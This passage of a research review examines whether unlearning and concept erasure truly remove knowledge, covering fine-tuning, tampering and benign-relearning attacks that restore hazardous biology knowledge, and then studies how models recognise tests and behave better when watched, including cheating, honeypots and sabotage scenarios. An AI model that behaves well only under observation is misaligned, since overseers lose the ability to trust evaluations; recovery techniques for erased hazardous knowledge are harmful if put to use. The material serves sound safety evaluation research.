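Recovering an erased concept by textual inversion does not prove that the frozen weights still contained it. Xie and colleagues argue that any recovery must come from those weights, because nothing else in the model has changed. But the training videos come from the unerased model, and the learned words can carry information from them. Textual inversion is also a standard way to make a generator depict a new object from a few pictures.

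One check is evidence that the videos do not supply everything. When training started from random vectors, the nudity rate ended at 19.4 per cent, no higher than without PROBE. It rose to 28.9 per cent only when training started from the concept's original word vector. If the videos alone had taught the model the concept, a random start might have worked too. However, the optimiser may have got stuck, and repeating the run from many random starts would help to show whether it did.

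Human ratings are another reason for caution, because they did not always agree with the detector. For objects erased with T2VUnlearning, the detection rate rose after PROBE, but the average human score for the object's presence fell from 0.70 to 0.52. Human scores for the faces of two politicians also fell. For nudity in a larger model with SAFREE, people agreed with the detector, and their average score rose from 0.70 to 1.27. So some of the measured recovery is visible to people, but some may come from features that only the detector responds to.

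The extra-noise test of Lu and colleagues is much less open to the objection, because random noise contains no information about cats and the only information comes from choosing the best image afterwards. Shi and colleagues ran a version with 24 sampler settings per prompt. Choosing one image out of 24 supplies at most log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits, far too few to describe an animal. With this choice, the concept came back in 38 of the 67 combinations, at an average rate of 39 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for the default setting alone. For those combinations, the evidence that the erased model could still draw the concept doesn't depend on anything taken from the original model.

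Choosing the best of 24 images also favours the detector's false positives. In the first run, one detector accepted entirely black images, which the researchers had to filter out. The test therefore needs a control that runs the same search with prompts for something else and counts how often the detector still finds the concept.

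## Fine-tuning recovery and information left in the weights

A fine-tuning recovery test trains the model further after erasure and checks whether the erased knowledge returns. Unlike tests that use prompts, learned inputs or added directions, it changes the model's weights. The threat is realistic because anyone who downloads a model can train it. But training can also teach a model things it never knew, so the tester has to distinguish knowledge that remained in the weights from knowledge the new training supplied.

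### What it means to remove a fact from the weights

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal for single facts. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949 (the answer is 1948). Let Y be the answer, θ the model's weights after ordinary training, and U the unlearning procedure. U has fully removed the answer if and only if

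I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here I is mutual information, so the condition means that the unlearned weights and the answer Y are statistically independent. This only makes sense if Y is random, so we can imagine training many models, some in a world where the answer is 1948 and others in a world where it is 1949, with the training texts changed to match. The weights also vary from run to run because training involves chance. The answer is gone if nobody can tell from a model's unlearned weights, better than chance, which world the model came from.

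The definition works only for questions whose answers can't be inferred from other knowledge. A model can use general information about the World Health Organization to rule out 1748 as its founding year, even without having stored the date. Its weights would therefore still contain some information about the date after a perfect edit.

This condition is stricter than the earlier conditions on representations. If the weights are independent of Y, then by the data-processing argument every probe and prompt must fail unless the input reveals the answer. The reverse does not hold. Deeb and Roger note that probes do poorly on models edited with RMU, although suitable prompts can still extract the knowledge.

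### Training on some facts and testing others

Nobody can calculate this mutual information for a real model, which has only one set of weights and one true answer per question. Deeb and Roger estimate it with a set of facts that the model knows and that don't help anyone to guess one another:

1. Apply the unlearning method to the whole set.
2. Split the set at random into two parts, T and V.
3. Train the unlearned model on the correct answers to the questions in T.
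4. Score the model on the questions in V.

The facts in T give no information about those in V, so if the answers to V are gone from the weights, accuracy on V should stay near chance after training on T. If it rises well above chance, the weights must still have held the answers. The test assumes that the unlearning method suppressed all the facts in a similar way, so that training that undoes the suppression for T also undoes it for V.

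Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. They used four sets of facts: the years of twentieth-century events, exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, WMDP questions filtered to reduce overlap, and invented birthdays. Each set had 628 questions in T and 157 in V. For MMLU, T and V came from different groups of subjects. Unlearning used plain text, while the later training and scoring used multiple-choice questions, so suppressing one format was not enough to pass the test.

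They summarise the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same training)

In an invented example, unlearning lowers a model's accuracy on V to 29 per cent, and training on T raises it to 65 per cent. The original model scores 72 per cent after the same training, so the recovery rate is 65/72, or 90 per cent. The original model is also trained on T because this may improve its accuracy, for instance by teaching it the question format.

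A model that had lost every answer would still get 25 per cent of four-option questions right by guessing, so the target recovery rate is 25/72, or 35 per cent, rather than zero. Subtracting chance from both accuracies makes the target zero, and the recovery rate in the example becomes 40/47, or 85 per cent.

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods: gradient difference, which raises the loss on the text to be forgotten while keeping it low on other text; training the model on wrong answers; and RMU. They set each method's strength so that accuracy on material to be kept fell by no more than 5 per cent. For knowledge from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with every method. On the historical years, training on T still restored high accuracy on V even when they made RMU so strong that accuracy on the material to be kept fell to 25 per cent.

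### Can the test produce a low score?

The results on invented birthdays are important because they show that the test does not always find surviving knowledge. The model learned these birthdays only through the researchers' fine-tuning. After unlearning with gradient difference or wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35 per cent. Guessing alone gives at least 25 per cent, so little of the knowledge came back. Most of it came back after unlearning with RMU.

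For reference, the researchers also took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays and trained it on T. Its best accuracy on V, over a range of training settings, was 31.2 per cent. Choosing the best result could account for much of the excess over 25 per cent. Training on T alone therefore could not have produced high accuracy on V.

They then built a model that certainly still held the knowledge. They trained only the first half of its layers on the birthdays, until the model was 98 per cent accurate. They then froze those layers and trained the second half to suppress some birthdays but not others. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35 per cent, and training on T brought it back to 83 per cent. This is a useful positive control because the test detected the suppressed birthdays even though the edit had to hide particular people's birthdays without disturbing the rest.

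Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge added by fine-tuning is superficial and therefore easier to remove. If so, benchmarks that fine-tune a model on invented facts and then erase them overstate how reliably unlearning removes knowledge from the original training.

The test can also miss knowledge. If an edit hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on T might undo the edit only for T. The full definition would require the best possible attack to fail, and training on T is only one attack.

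### Why relearning speed is ambiguous

Older recovery tests trained the unlearned model on the erased material itself and counted the steps until the model relearned it. Fast relearning suggests that some of the information was still in the weights, but Deeb and Roger object that there is no reliable standard for "fast". This training also teaches the model the answers, so the tester has to keep it short. If the tester trains on T and tests on a separate set V, the training can run much longer without re-teaching the answers to V.

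In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained small two-layer networks to report whether an input satisfied any of several clauses, such as "variables 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true". They treated each clause as a concept and erased one with each of three methods: gradient ascent, the task-vector method (which Lu and colleagues also tested on image generators), and distillation, in which a student network learns from the original using only data without the clause.

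The table shows the median number of passes through the training data before the network again recognised 80 per cent of the inputs satisfying the erased clause. The last column gives the share of runs that reached this level within 60 passes when the training data covered only the other clauses.

| Erasure method | Passes, trained on erased clause | Runs recovered, trained on other clauses |
|---|---|---|
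| Gradient ascent | 7 | 46% |
| Task vector | 10 | 83% |
| Distillation | 17 | 0% |

The distilled networks encoded the clauses in a way almost unrelated to the original, so their relearning time is roughly the time needed to learn the clause from scratch. Networks that had kept nearly all of the old encoding relearned the clause only about twice as fast. A tester needs the baseline of 17 passes to judge whether seven is quick. Training on the other clauses separated the methods better, but it too failed to bring back the clause in more than half of the gradient-ascent runs, although the weights had hardly changed.

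Relearning after pruning, which deletes parts of a network, is ambiguous for the same reason. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) pruned neurons associated with a concept and found that retraining quickly brought the concept back in other neurons. The network may have learned the concept again from scratch, or it may have built on related features that the pruning missed.

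### Tampering tests across unlearning methods

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared eight unlearning methods on a version of Llama 3 8B. They tested 65 edited models with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, meaning changes to the model's activations or weights. For six of the methods, the table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where chance is 25 per cent. The last column gives a score for the model's long answers before any attack, and this score partly reflects how fluently the model writes. RepNoise adds noise to the model's representations of harmful text, representation rerouting pushes them away from their original directions, and TAR trains a model to resist tampering.

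| Unlearning method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering | Long-answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

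Against representation rerouting, the best prompt attack raised accuracy by just two points, while tampering raised it by 40. Testing with prompt attacks alone would therefore have made the method look almost completely successful. Fine-tuning with at most 16 training steps and 128 examples recovered more than 30 points for every method that preserved the model's general abilities.

Some runs fine-tuned the model on papers from the collection used for the unlearning, so the best scores could partly reflect knowledge the model learned again. But this can hardly explain all of the recovery. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. WMDP has about 1,270 biology questions, so those 64 examples would have had to teach the model the answers to more than 300 of them.

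Fine-tuning tests are also useful for models whose weights stay private. For 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. When the UK AI Security Institute added a private prompt attack, fine-tuning still recovered at least as much for 60 of the 65. A fine-tuning test can therefore give a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might recover, at least for models derived from the same base model.

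### Recovery, repair and collapse

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) applied the same short training to models edited with 11 unlearning methods. The next table gives accuracy for six of these methods on Llama 3.1 8B, which originally scored 69.8 per cent on the biology questions and 65.7 per cent on general ones. NPO and DPO adapt methods that train a model to prefer some answers to others, and Adaptive-RMU is a variant of RMU.

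| Unlearning method | Biology, before training | Biology, after training | General, before training | General, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obliviate | 70.0% | 70.7% | 65.9% | 66.7% |
| DPO | 64.1% | 69.8% | 64.1% | 65.7% |
| NPO | 52.9% | 69.4% | 62.9% | 64.7% |
| RMU | 32.9% | 69.4% | 64.7% | 64.6% |
| Adaptive-RMU | 26.9% | 68.7% | 61.4% | 64.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.7% | 26.8% | 28.7% |

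Accuracy recovered most for the methods that had looked best before fine-tuning. It rose by 41.8 points for Adaptive-RMU and only 5.7 for DPO, partly because DPO had suppressed little in the first place. Both models ended close to the original model's accuracy. Ranking methods by points regained would make DPO look more robust than Adaptive-RMU, although neither had removed much.

Obliviate barely changed this model, so the treated model can substitute for the original model given the same training. Measured against it, the biology recovery rates for DPO, NPO, RMU and Adaptive-RMU were all between 97 and 99 per cent. These rates are not directly comparable with Deeb and Roger's, because the training here used 50 documents from the collection to be forgotten and could have re-taught some answers.

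The model edited with gradient ascent regained no accuracy on biology after fine-tuning, but its general accuracy was also close to chance before and after. The edit had left it unable to answer any kind of question, so its failure on biology is weak evidence that the weights no longer held information about biology.

The same method gave a different result on Zephyr 7B, another language model. The training raised general accuracy from 0.263 to 0.545, and average accuracy on the biology and cyberattack questions from 0.245 to 0.410. Ataee and Triantafillou conclude that the training had partly repaired a collapsed model instead of restoring the targeted knowledge. The model regained 83 per cent of its lost general accuracy, but only 55 per cent of its lost accuracy on the hazardous subjects. Some knowledge of those subjects must have come from the old weights or the new documents, but a tester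 who looked only at the 16.5-point gain on them would not have noticed that the model's general ability had also partly recovered.

TRIAGE itself examines the weights without any further training. For each weight θᵢ, it averages the squared gradient of the model's loss L over a set of texts:

Fᵢ = average of (∂L/∂θᵢ)²

A large value means that the loss on these texts is sensitive to that weight. The score is the relative change in the whole list of values, ‖F − F′‖/‖F‖, where F comes from the original model and F′ from the edited one. On general text, the score was 11 to 16 per cent for the broken Llama models that the researchers retrained, and below 3 per cent for those that still worked. A high score on general text can therefore indicate that a failed recovery may be due to collapse.

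The score cannot prove that the knowledge was removed. Across the 11 Llama models, a larger change on the hazardous text tended to go with more recovery (rank correlation 0.65). Ataee and Triantafillou say such a change could reflect removal, suppression or a different way of expressing the knowledge.

### Recovery from harmless data

Training a model on unrelated data can bring back erased knowledge, which researchers call benign relearning. This is strong evidence that some of the knowledge remained in the weights, because the data cannot have supplied the answers. It also means that someone who adapts a model for a harmless purpose might undo the erasure by accident.

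*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that training on related topics had much less of an advantage for recovery than an earlier benchmark, BLUR, had suggested. BLUR trained on each dataset for a fixed number of passes, so larger datasets got more training steps. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a score at the end could miss the peak. Most of the advantage disappeared when every dataset got the same number of steps and the highest score was used. In a test about Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text worked about as well as text about the character.

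That comparison measured how closely the wording of the model's answers matched the original's, and this match could improve without the facts returning. In a second experiment, the researchers took a model trained on questions about 200 invented authors and made it unlearn ten of them. The test questions gave a birthplace and date of birth and required the author's exact full name. One training set asked other questions about the same ten authors, and another asked for the full names of different authors.

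The second set consistently restored more of the erased names. At one stage of gradient ascent, training on the questions about the same authors restored none of them, while training on the questions about other authors' names quickly brought them back. The first set contained the erased names, in sentences about where the authors were born, so the model had more opportunity to relearn them from that set. The unlearning seems to have suppressed a form of answer more than the facts behind it. This may partly explain why training on T works so well, since the questions in T and V have the same format.

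Yoon and colleagues reduced benign relearning by rewording the material in many ways before unlearning it. A tester should also try fine-tuning such a model on other kinds of data, because the rewording targets the similarity that the benign relearning test relies on.

In their two-layer networks, Kodama and colleagues could see what happened to the weights. For each neuron and clause, they compared the change made by the erasure, d₀, with the change made by later training, d_f. They then calculated how much of d_f lay along the same line as d₀:

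parallel fraction = ‖part of d_f parallel to d₀‖ / ‖d_f‖

For a clause with four variables, a random change would have an average parallel fraction of about 0.42. After the task-vector method, the averages were between 0.91 and 1.00, even when the training data covered only unrelated clauses. This measure does not distinguish moving back along the line from moving further away, but the networks recognised the erased clause again, which suggests that the weights moved back.

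Kodama and colleagues cite *The Illusion of Unlearning* (George and colleagues, 2025), which found that erased concepts can also return when people fine-tune text-to-image models on unrelated data. This avoids the main objection to restoring a concept with a direction or a learned input, because unrelated images cannot teach the model what a cat looks like. A tester can therefore fine-tune an erased generator on images that don't contain the concept, then repeat the behavioural tests.

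Some edits are so shallow that the erased knowledge can be recovered without any training. Ataee and Triantafillou cite research in which quantization, which rounds the weights to save memory, brought back supposedly unlearned knowledge. Rounding adds no facts, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

### Models that never learned the material

Ideally, a tester would judge how quickly an erased model relearns by comparing it with a model that never saw the material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained such models in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered documents related to hazardous biology out of the training data, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They also trained a model on unfiltered data for comparison.

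The filtered models still substantially resisted fine-tuning after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much training as the best methods applied after ordinary training could withstand. Those tokens amount to only about 1/1,800 of the original training data, so this resistance is large by the standards of fine-tuning but not of training from scratch. The filtering did not measurably reduce unrelated abilities.

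If an edited model relearned as slowly as a filtered one, that would be consistent with removal. Che and colleagues' models regained most of their knowledge within 16 steps. But the two experiments used different models and data, so the ratio of 10,000 to 16 does not measure how much knowledge the edits left behind. A fair comparison needs the same architecture, training and questions for both models.

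Filtered models may also make relearning look harder than it should be. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filtered too much. Their stronger filter removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training stage, including any with two or more terms from a blocklist. Some of these documents probably covered ordinary biology, and a model without that background may need longer to learn the hazardous part. An edited model that kept the background could relearn faster than the filtered model even if the edit had removed every target fact, so the ideal reference model would lack only the target knowledge.

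O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering also doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information supplied in its prompt, for example by a search tool. This doesn't show that the knowledge is still in the weights, because the prompt supplied it.

### When an edit only makes training harder

Some methods try to stop recovery by making a model hard to train. If recovery then fails, the knowledge may be gone, or the training may not have worked.

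Suppose a model stores fact i as a number kᵢ, which is +1 or −1, and outputs a·b·kᵢ, where the weights a and b are shared by all facts. An edit sets a and b to 0, so every output is 0. The gradients for a, b and kᵢ are proportional to b·kᵢ, a·kᵢ and a·b, respectively. All three are 0, so gradient training never changes anything, even though the model still stores every answer. If the tester first set a and b to 0.01, training on T would increase both, and the answers to V would return.

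Real edits are less extreme, but they can cause the same confusion. Deeb and Roger tested a model protected with RepNoise, a method designed to resist harmful fine-tuning. They tried a wider range of training settings than for the other methods and reached about the same accuracy as when they trained the original model. A tester who tried only a few settings might have reported that the knowledge was gone.

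TAR resisted fine-tuning better in Che and colleagues' tests, where only one of nine attacks raised accuracy by more than ten points. But the edited models had trouble writing fluently, and this damage may have hidden knowledge that remained in their weights. Deeb and Roger add that TAR's developers found it vulnerable to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights.

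A tester can investigate a failed recovery by teaching the edited model newly invented facts in the same subject and format. If the model learns them about as easily as the original model does, its training works and the failed recovery is better evidence of removal. If it can't learn them, the failed recovery is only weak evidence that the old facts are gone. The tester can also change the optimiser, add a little random noise to the weights, or train a different subset of them.

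An edit that only makes training harder can still be worthwhile. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may require only that the knowledge be hard enough to reach. But a claim that it is hard enough needs to be tested against the effort an attacker might make.

### Designing a recovery test

A never-trained reference shows how much accuracy the new training produces by itself. If a_U, a_O and a_N are the accuracies on V of the unlearned, original and never-trained models after the same training, a corrected recovery rate is

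(a_U − a_N) / (a_O − a_N)

The corrected rate is 0 if the unlearned model does no better than a model that never knew the facts, and 1 if it does as well as the original. In the invented example, a_U was 65 per cent and a_O was 72 per cent. If a model that never knew the facts scored 30 per cent, the corrected rate would be 83 per cent.

Training a large model from scratch to obtain a_N is usually too expensive. A cheaper option is to fine-tune the model on invented facts and use the model from before fine-tuning as the reference. However, facts taught by fine-tuning may be easier to erase than those learned in pretraining. A small model trained on filtered data avoids this problem, but it may behave differently from the large one.

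The tester should measure general ability in all models before and after the recovery training. If general ability was already near chance after the edit, a failed recovery is uninformative. If it rises sharply during the training, as it did in Zephyr 7B, some of the apparent recovery of the concept is repair of general ability. Questions from a neighbouring subject also help, because an edit can damage a model's knowledge of ordinary biology while leaving its knowledge of history intact.

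A single training budget can also mislead. Ataee and Triantafillou used only one and note that stronger training would recover more. It is better to record accuracy throughout training at several budgets, the same for every model. The tester should choose the stopping point on a third set of facts and use V only once. V should also be large enough to detect the smallest recovery that matters. Deeb and Roger's two runs, with 157 questions each, together had a margin of error of up to 5.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a recovery of 40 points but not one of 3.

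Abilities are harder to test than facts. Deeb and Roger point out that a skill such as programming does not divide into independent parts, so training a model on some programming tasks will teach it others. The tester then has to compare how quickly the edited model and a model never trained on the skill learn it, and interpret any difference as cautiously as other measurements of relearning speed.

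## Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, already gathers safety evidence by suppressing a concept. It intervenes inside a model to weaken the model's recognition that an input is a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and checks whether the model then behaves worse. If it doesn't, we have more reason to expect the good behaviour seen in tests to continue in ordinary use. The strength of this evidence depends on how far the intervention suppresses the recognition and on what else it changes.

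### Why evaluators want to suppress it

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves the same way in the test as it would in use. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives a recent example of a model that does not. In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. These results come from one task, and peralice calls the work tentative.

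Models sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic's pre-release testing report for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the *System Card* (2025), found such remarks or related refusals in about 13 per cent of transcripts from automated audits. The model rarely took harmful actions when it made such a remark. Evaluators could discard those transcripts, but this helps only if models always mention their suspicions.

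Models do not seem to reliably mention when they suspect a test. The UK AI Security Institute asked two Claude models, after an interaction, whether it had been a test. Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3 per cent of cases, down from 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* as a reason not to rely on what models write.

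Anthropic withheld the full results of three families of test scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5. The company explained that the model often recognised the scenarios and that Anthropic did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### Inhibition is not erasure

Anthropic suppresses evaluation awareness with a form of steering it calls inhibition. Inhibition subtracts αv from each activation vector at a chosen layer, where v is a vector that seems to represent the concept and α sets the strength. This is the opposite of the edit that Shi and colleagues used to bring back erased concepts. Because it subtracts the same αv whether or not the input is a test, the difference between the two class means stays the same. Adding αv back restores the original vectors, so a new probe at that layer can predict the concept exactly as well as before.

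For example, suppose tests have the value 3 along v and ordinary requests have the value 1. A probe trained before the edit has its threshold at 2. Subtracting 2 from every input gives 1 for tests and −1 for ordinary requests. The old probe now labels everything as an ordinary request, but a new probe with a threshold of 0 labels every input correctly. If the two classes were equally common, LEACE would move both to 2, and no probe could separate them.

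Inhibition can still change what later layers do. A unit that computes ReLU(x − 2) gives 1 for tests and 0 for ordinary requests before the subtraction, but 0 for both afterward. A unit that computes ReLU(x) still distinguishes them after the subtraction, giving 1 for tests and 0 for ordinary requests. The same edit can therefore disable one use of the concept and leave another intact.

### The experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5

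Anthropic inhibited 14 vectors, one at a time. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's middle layer. Four of these ten were more active on misalignment tests in the final model than at an early stage of its later training. Anthropic labelled them "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". The researchers found the other six less systematically, for example by looking at which features were active when the model said it was being tested.

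Each of the last four vectors came from a pair of prompts. For one, the researchers took the activations at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted those at the end of "The following is a real scenario". The other three pairs contrasted a hypothetical situation with a current one, a test with an ordinary conversation, and a test with no description.

They applied each vector at every position in the text. They tuned the strengths by hand to produce a large effect without making the output incoherent, and excluded garbled transcripts. The table shows the results on three sets of scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. The honeypots are invented situations in which, for example, an AI agent could delete evidence against itself. The last column gives the rate for an earlier model without inhibition.

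| Scenarios | Spoken awareness, no inhibition | Misaligned actions, no inhibition | Misaligned actions, inhibited | Misaligned actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not reported |

On the honeypots, every vector significantly reduced how often the model mentioned being tested. With most vectors, the model took misaligned actions in at most 5 per cent of cases. With only 100 honeypot prompts, a rate of 1 per cent is a single response, but 8 or 9 misaligned responses are hard to attribute to chance when the model without inhibition produced none.

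As a control, the researchers inhibited ten random features. This reduced spoken awareness less than inhibiting the chosen features did and produced no misaligned actions, which is good evidence that a change of this size does not cause misbehaviour by itself. The random features had the same length as the chosen ones, but the four contrastive vectors varied in length, so the control is less suitable for them.

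An earlier version of the model was more sensitive to inhibition. With almost every vector, it stopped saying that it was being tested, and it sometimes took misaligned actions on the honeypots more often than Claude Sonnet 4 did. Anthropic concludes that the final model's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness, but that training also improved its behaviour in other ways.

Comparison with random features cannot rule out that a chosen vector contains something else that affects behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that its vectors might combine evaluation awareness with alignment, though it considers this less likely because the contrasting prompts never mention good or bad conduct. The concern is greater for the "fake or suspicious content" feature, which also makes words such as "fraud" and "suspicious" more likely in the output. Inhibiting it might make a model less wary of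 dishonest requests in general, including real ones. In longer automated audits, suppressing either this feature or the fictional-versus-real vector increased several kinds of bad behaviour, mostly going along with harmful instructions. That vector has no obvious connection with fraud, so a loss of wariness is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

Anthropic reports what the inhibited model wrote about being tested and how it behaved, but no probes of that model. A separate analysis examined internal signals in the earlier version, without inhibition. The researchers took ten responses to each of the 100 honeypots and looked at those that didn't mention a test. The activity of the four features predicted slightly better than chance which of these responses were misaligned. This suggests that the features play a small part in the model's normal behaviour, but it doesn't show how much recognition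 survived the inhibition.

### Claude Mythos Preview and later models

Anthropic repeated the experiment on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and published the results in April 2026. An automated pipeline wrote the contrasting prompts for three vectors. The first contrasted agents that do and don't recognise a test, the second contrasted monitored and unmonitored outputs, and the third contrasted agents that do and don't behave differently when observed.

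The controls were better matched than before because they were also vectors from pairs of sentences, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. The researchers steered at every layer with a strength of 0.1, on a scale where 1.0 matches the average length of the middle layer's activations. This was roughly the highest strength that did not produce garbled or odd text.

In automated audits, inhibition reduced how often the model said it was being tested and moderately increased misaligned behaviour. The rate of misaligned behaviour was still lower than in Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without inhibition. The largest increase was in cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. Deception rose slightly, but the grader gave no transcript more than 4 out of 10 for it.

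The same document describes a tool that turns an activation vector into a short description in words, which could have tested the inhibition more directly. On audit transcripts without any intervention, the tool helped to show that 7.6 per cent of the model's turns involved evaluation awareness, most of it unspoken. In about 2,700 turns of real coding work inside Anthropic, the figure was roughly 0.3 per cent. Anthropic also built a probe for evaluation awareness, but found it noisy and only weakly correlated with the tool's results. Anthropic does not report using the tool or the probe on the inhibited model, so the evidence that inhibition reduced recognition is again the drop in spoken mentions.

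Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.7, also in April 2026, with the same three vectors. The effect on deception and important omissions was slightly larger than in previous models but still modest. In June, the card for Claude Sonnet 5 stated that this model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier ones did, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

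The November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, a judge using internal readings concluded that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5 was 32 per cent. But according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the card gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changes as a result.

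### Separating awareness from refusal

Misbehaviour may rise after inhibition because the model has stopped recognising the test, or because the intervention has directly weakened its tendency to refuse. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tried to measure these two effects separately in QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

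The researchers compared neuron activity in sentences where the model wrote that it might be facing a test with activity in other sentences from the same chains of thought. They selected 5,000 neurons whose activity differed and fixed each at its average value in the other sentences. This goes further than steering, because a neuron with a constant value carries no information about the input. But the selected neurons are fewer than 0.3 per cent of the model's 1.77 million, and the rest could still carry the concept.

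Fixing 5,000 neurons reduced spoken awareness from between 12.6 and 51.8 per cent to at most 1.4 per cent in every model and benchmark in the main experiments. Fixing random neurons had little effect. Fixing the 5,000 neurons also made QwQ-32B refuse harmful requests less often.

Feng and colleagues tested whether the missing remarks caused this by choosing questions on which the model never mentioned a test, with or without the intervention. Refusals on these questions fell from 56.5 to 46.4 per cent with 30,000 neurons fixed, compared with 54.5 per cent with random neurons fixed. The removal of remarks about testing can't explain this fall, because the model made no such remarks on these questions even without the intervention.

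They then repeated the intervention in a way that left the refusal signal alone. Earlier research had found that a single direction in the activations largely controls refusal. If r is a vector of length 1 in that direction and Δ is the change that the intervention makes to a layer's output, the modified intervention makes the change

Δ − (Δ·r)r

The part of the output along r, the refusal signal, therefore stays as it was. Comparing the two interventions shows that the change in this signal accounted for 48 to 57 per cent of the fall in refusals, while the loss of spoken remarks accounted for at most 4 to 10 per cent. The remaining 39 to 47 per cent could come from unspoken awareness or from other internal changes.

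These results make it more plausible that suppressing test awareness in Anthropic's experiments also weakened refusal. Cooperation with misuse increased more than any other behaviour in Mythos Preview, and a weaker refusal signal would also increase it. Random vectors are a poor control for this side effect because they are unlikely to overlap much with the refusal direction. Feng and colleagues also tried ordinary steering on QwQ-32B, which reduced refusals on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents, but only weakly reduced spoken awareness.

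However, a change along r may be part of the intended effect. If recognising a test makes these neurons more active, and their activity then increases the refusal signal, removing the influence of evaluation awareness should weaken that signal. The modified intervention would wrongly preserve it. To distinguish the two cases, a tester could use harmful requests that the model treats as real. If the intervention makes the model comply with those more often too, it is affecting refusal directly. Anthropic could also subtract the refusal direction from its steering vectors and see whether misaligned behaviour still rises.

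The study also includes a probe, unlike the experiments on Claude. The probe is a direction that the researchers computed from texts about testing and deployment before the intervention. When they fixed 30,000 selected neurons, the probe's score before the model began reasoning fell by 1.98, but it also fell by 1.07 when they fixed random neurons instead. More than half of the drop may therefore have nothing to do with the selected neurons. The researchers also did not train a new probe on the edited model, so the information may still be present in a form the original probe does not detect.

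### A model that marks the tests it recognises

When a model doesn't mention a test, there is usually no way to tell whether it has recognised it. Donnelly and colleagues addressed this by training Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognises a test. They first trained it on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that do this. They then trained it on edited examples to stop it from discussing tests or the marker in its reasoning. The marker labels each response, so researchers can score steering without relying on whether the model says it is being tested.

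The researchers steered the model away from evaluation at six layers, using a direction derived by contrasting prompts about evaluators with prompts about real users. For comparison, they told the model in its instructions that it was not being evaluated. The table shows how often the marker appeared. In every column, the instructions also identified the model as a member of the fictional family.

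| Prompts | No intervention | Steered | Told it is not a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 99.7% | 90.6% | 0.1% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 99.9% | 79.1% | 0.5% |
| Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 63.2% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| Real users' chats (WildChat) | 14.8% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Tests of evaluation awareness (EvalAwareBench) | 11.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

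Steering almost eliminated the marker on prompts where it was already uncommon, but had much less effect on prompts that the model nearly always recognised as tests. On exam questions, suppression failed nine times out of ten. Evaluators most need it to work on obvious tests like these.

If the marker still appears at a high rate, the model probably still recognizes the test. A low rate is weaker evidence, because the steering may have removed the recognition or only the habit of marking it. Likewise, the instruction may lead the model to believe the question is real, or only to leave out the marker.

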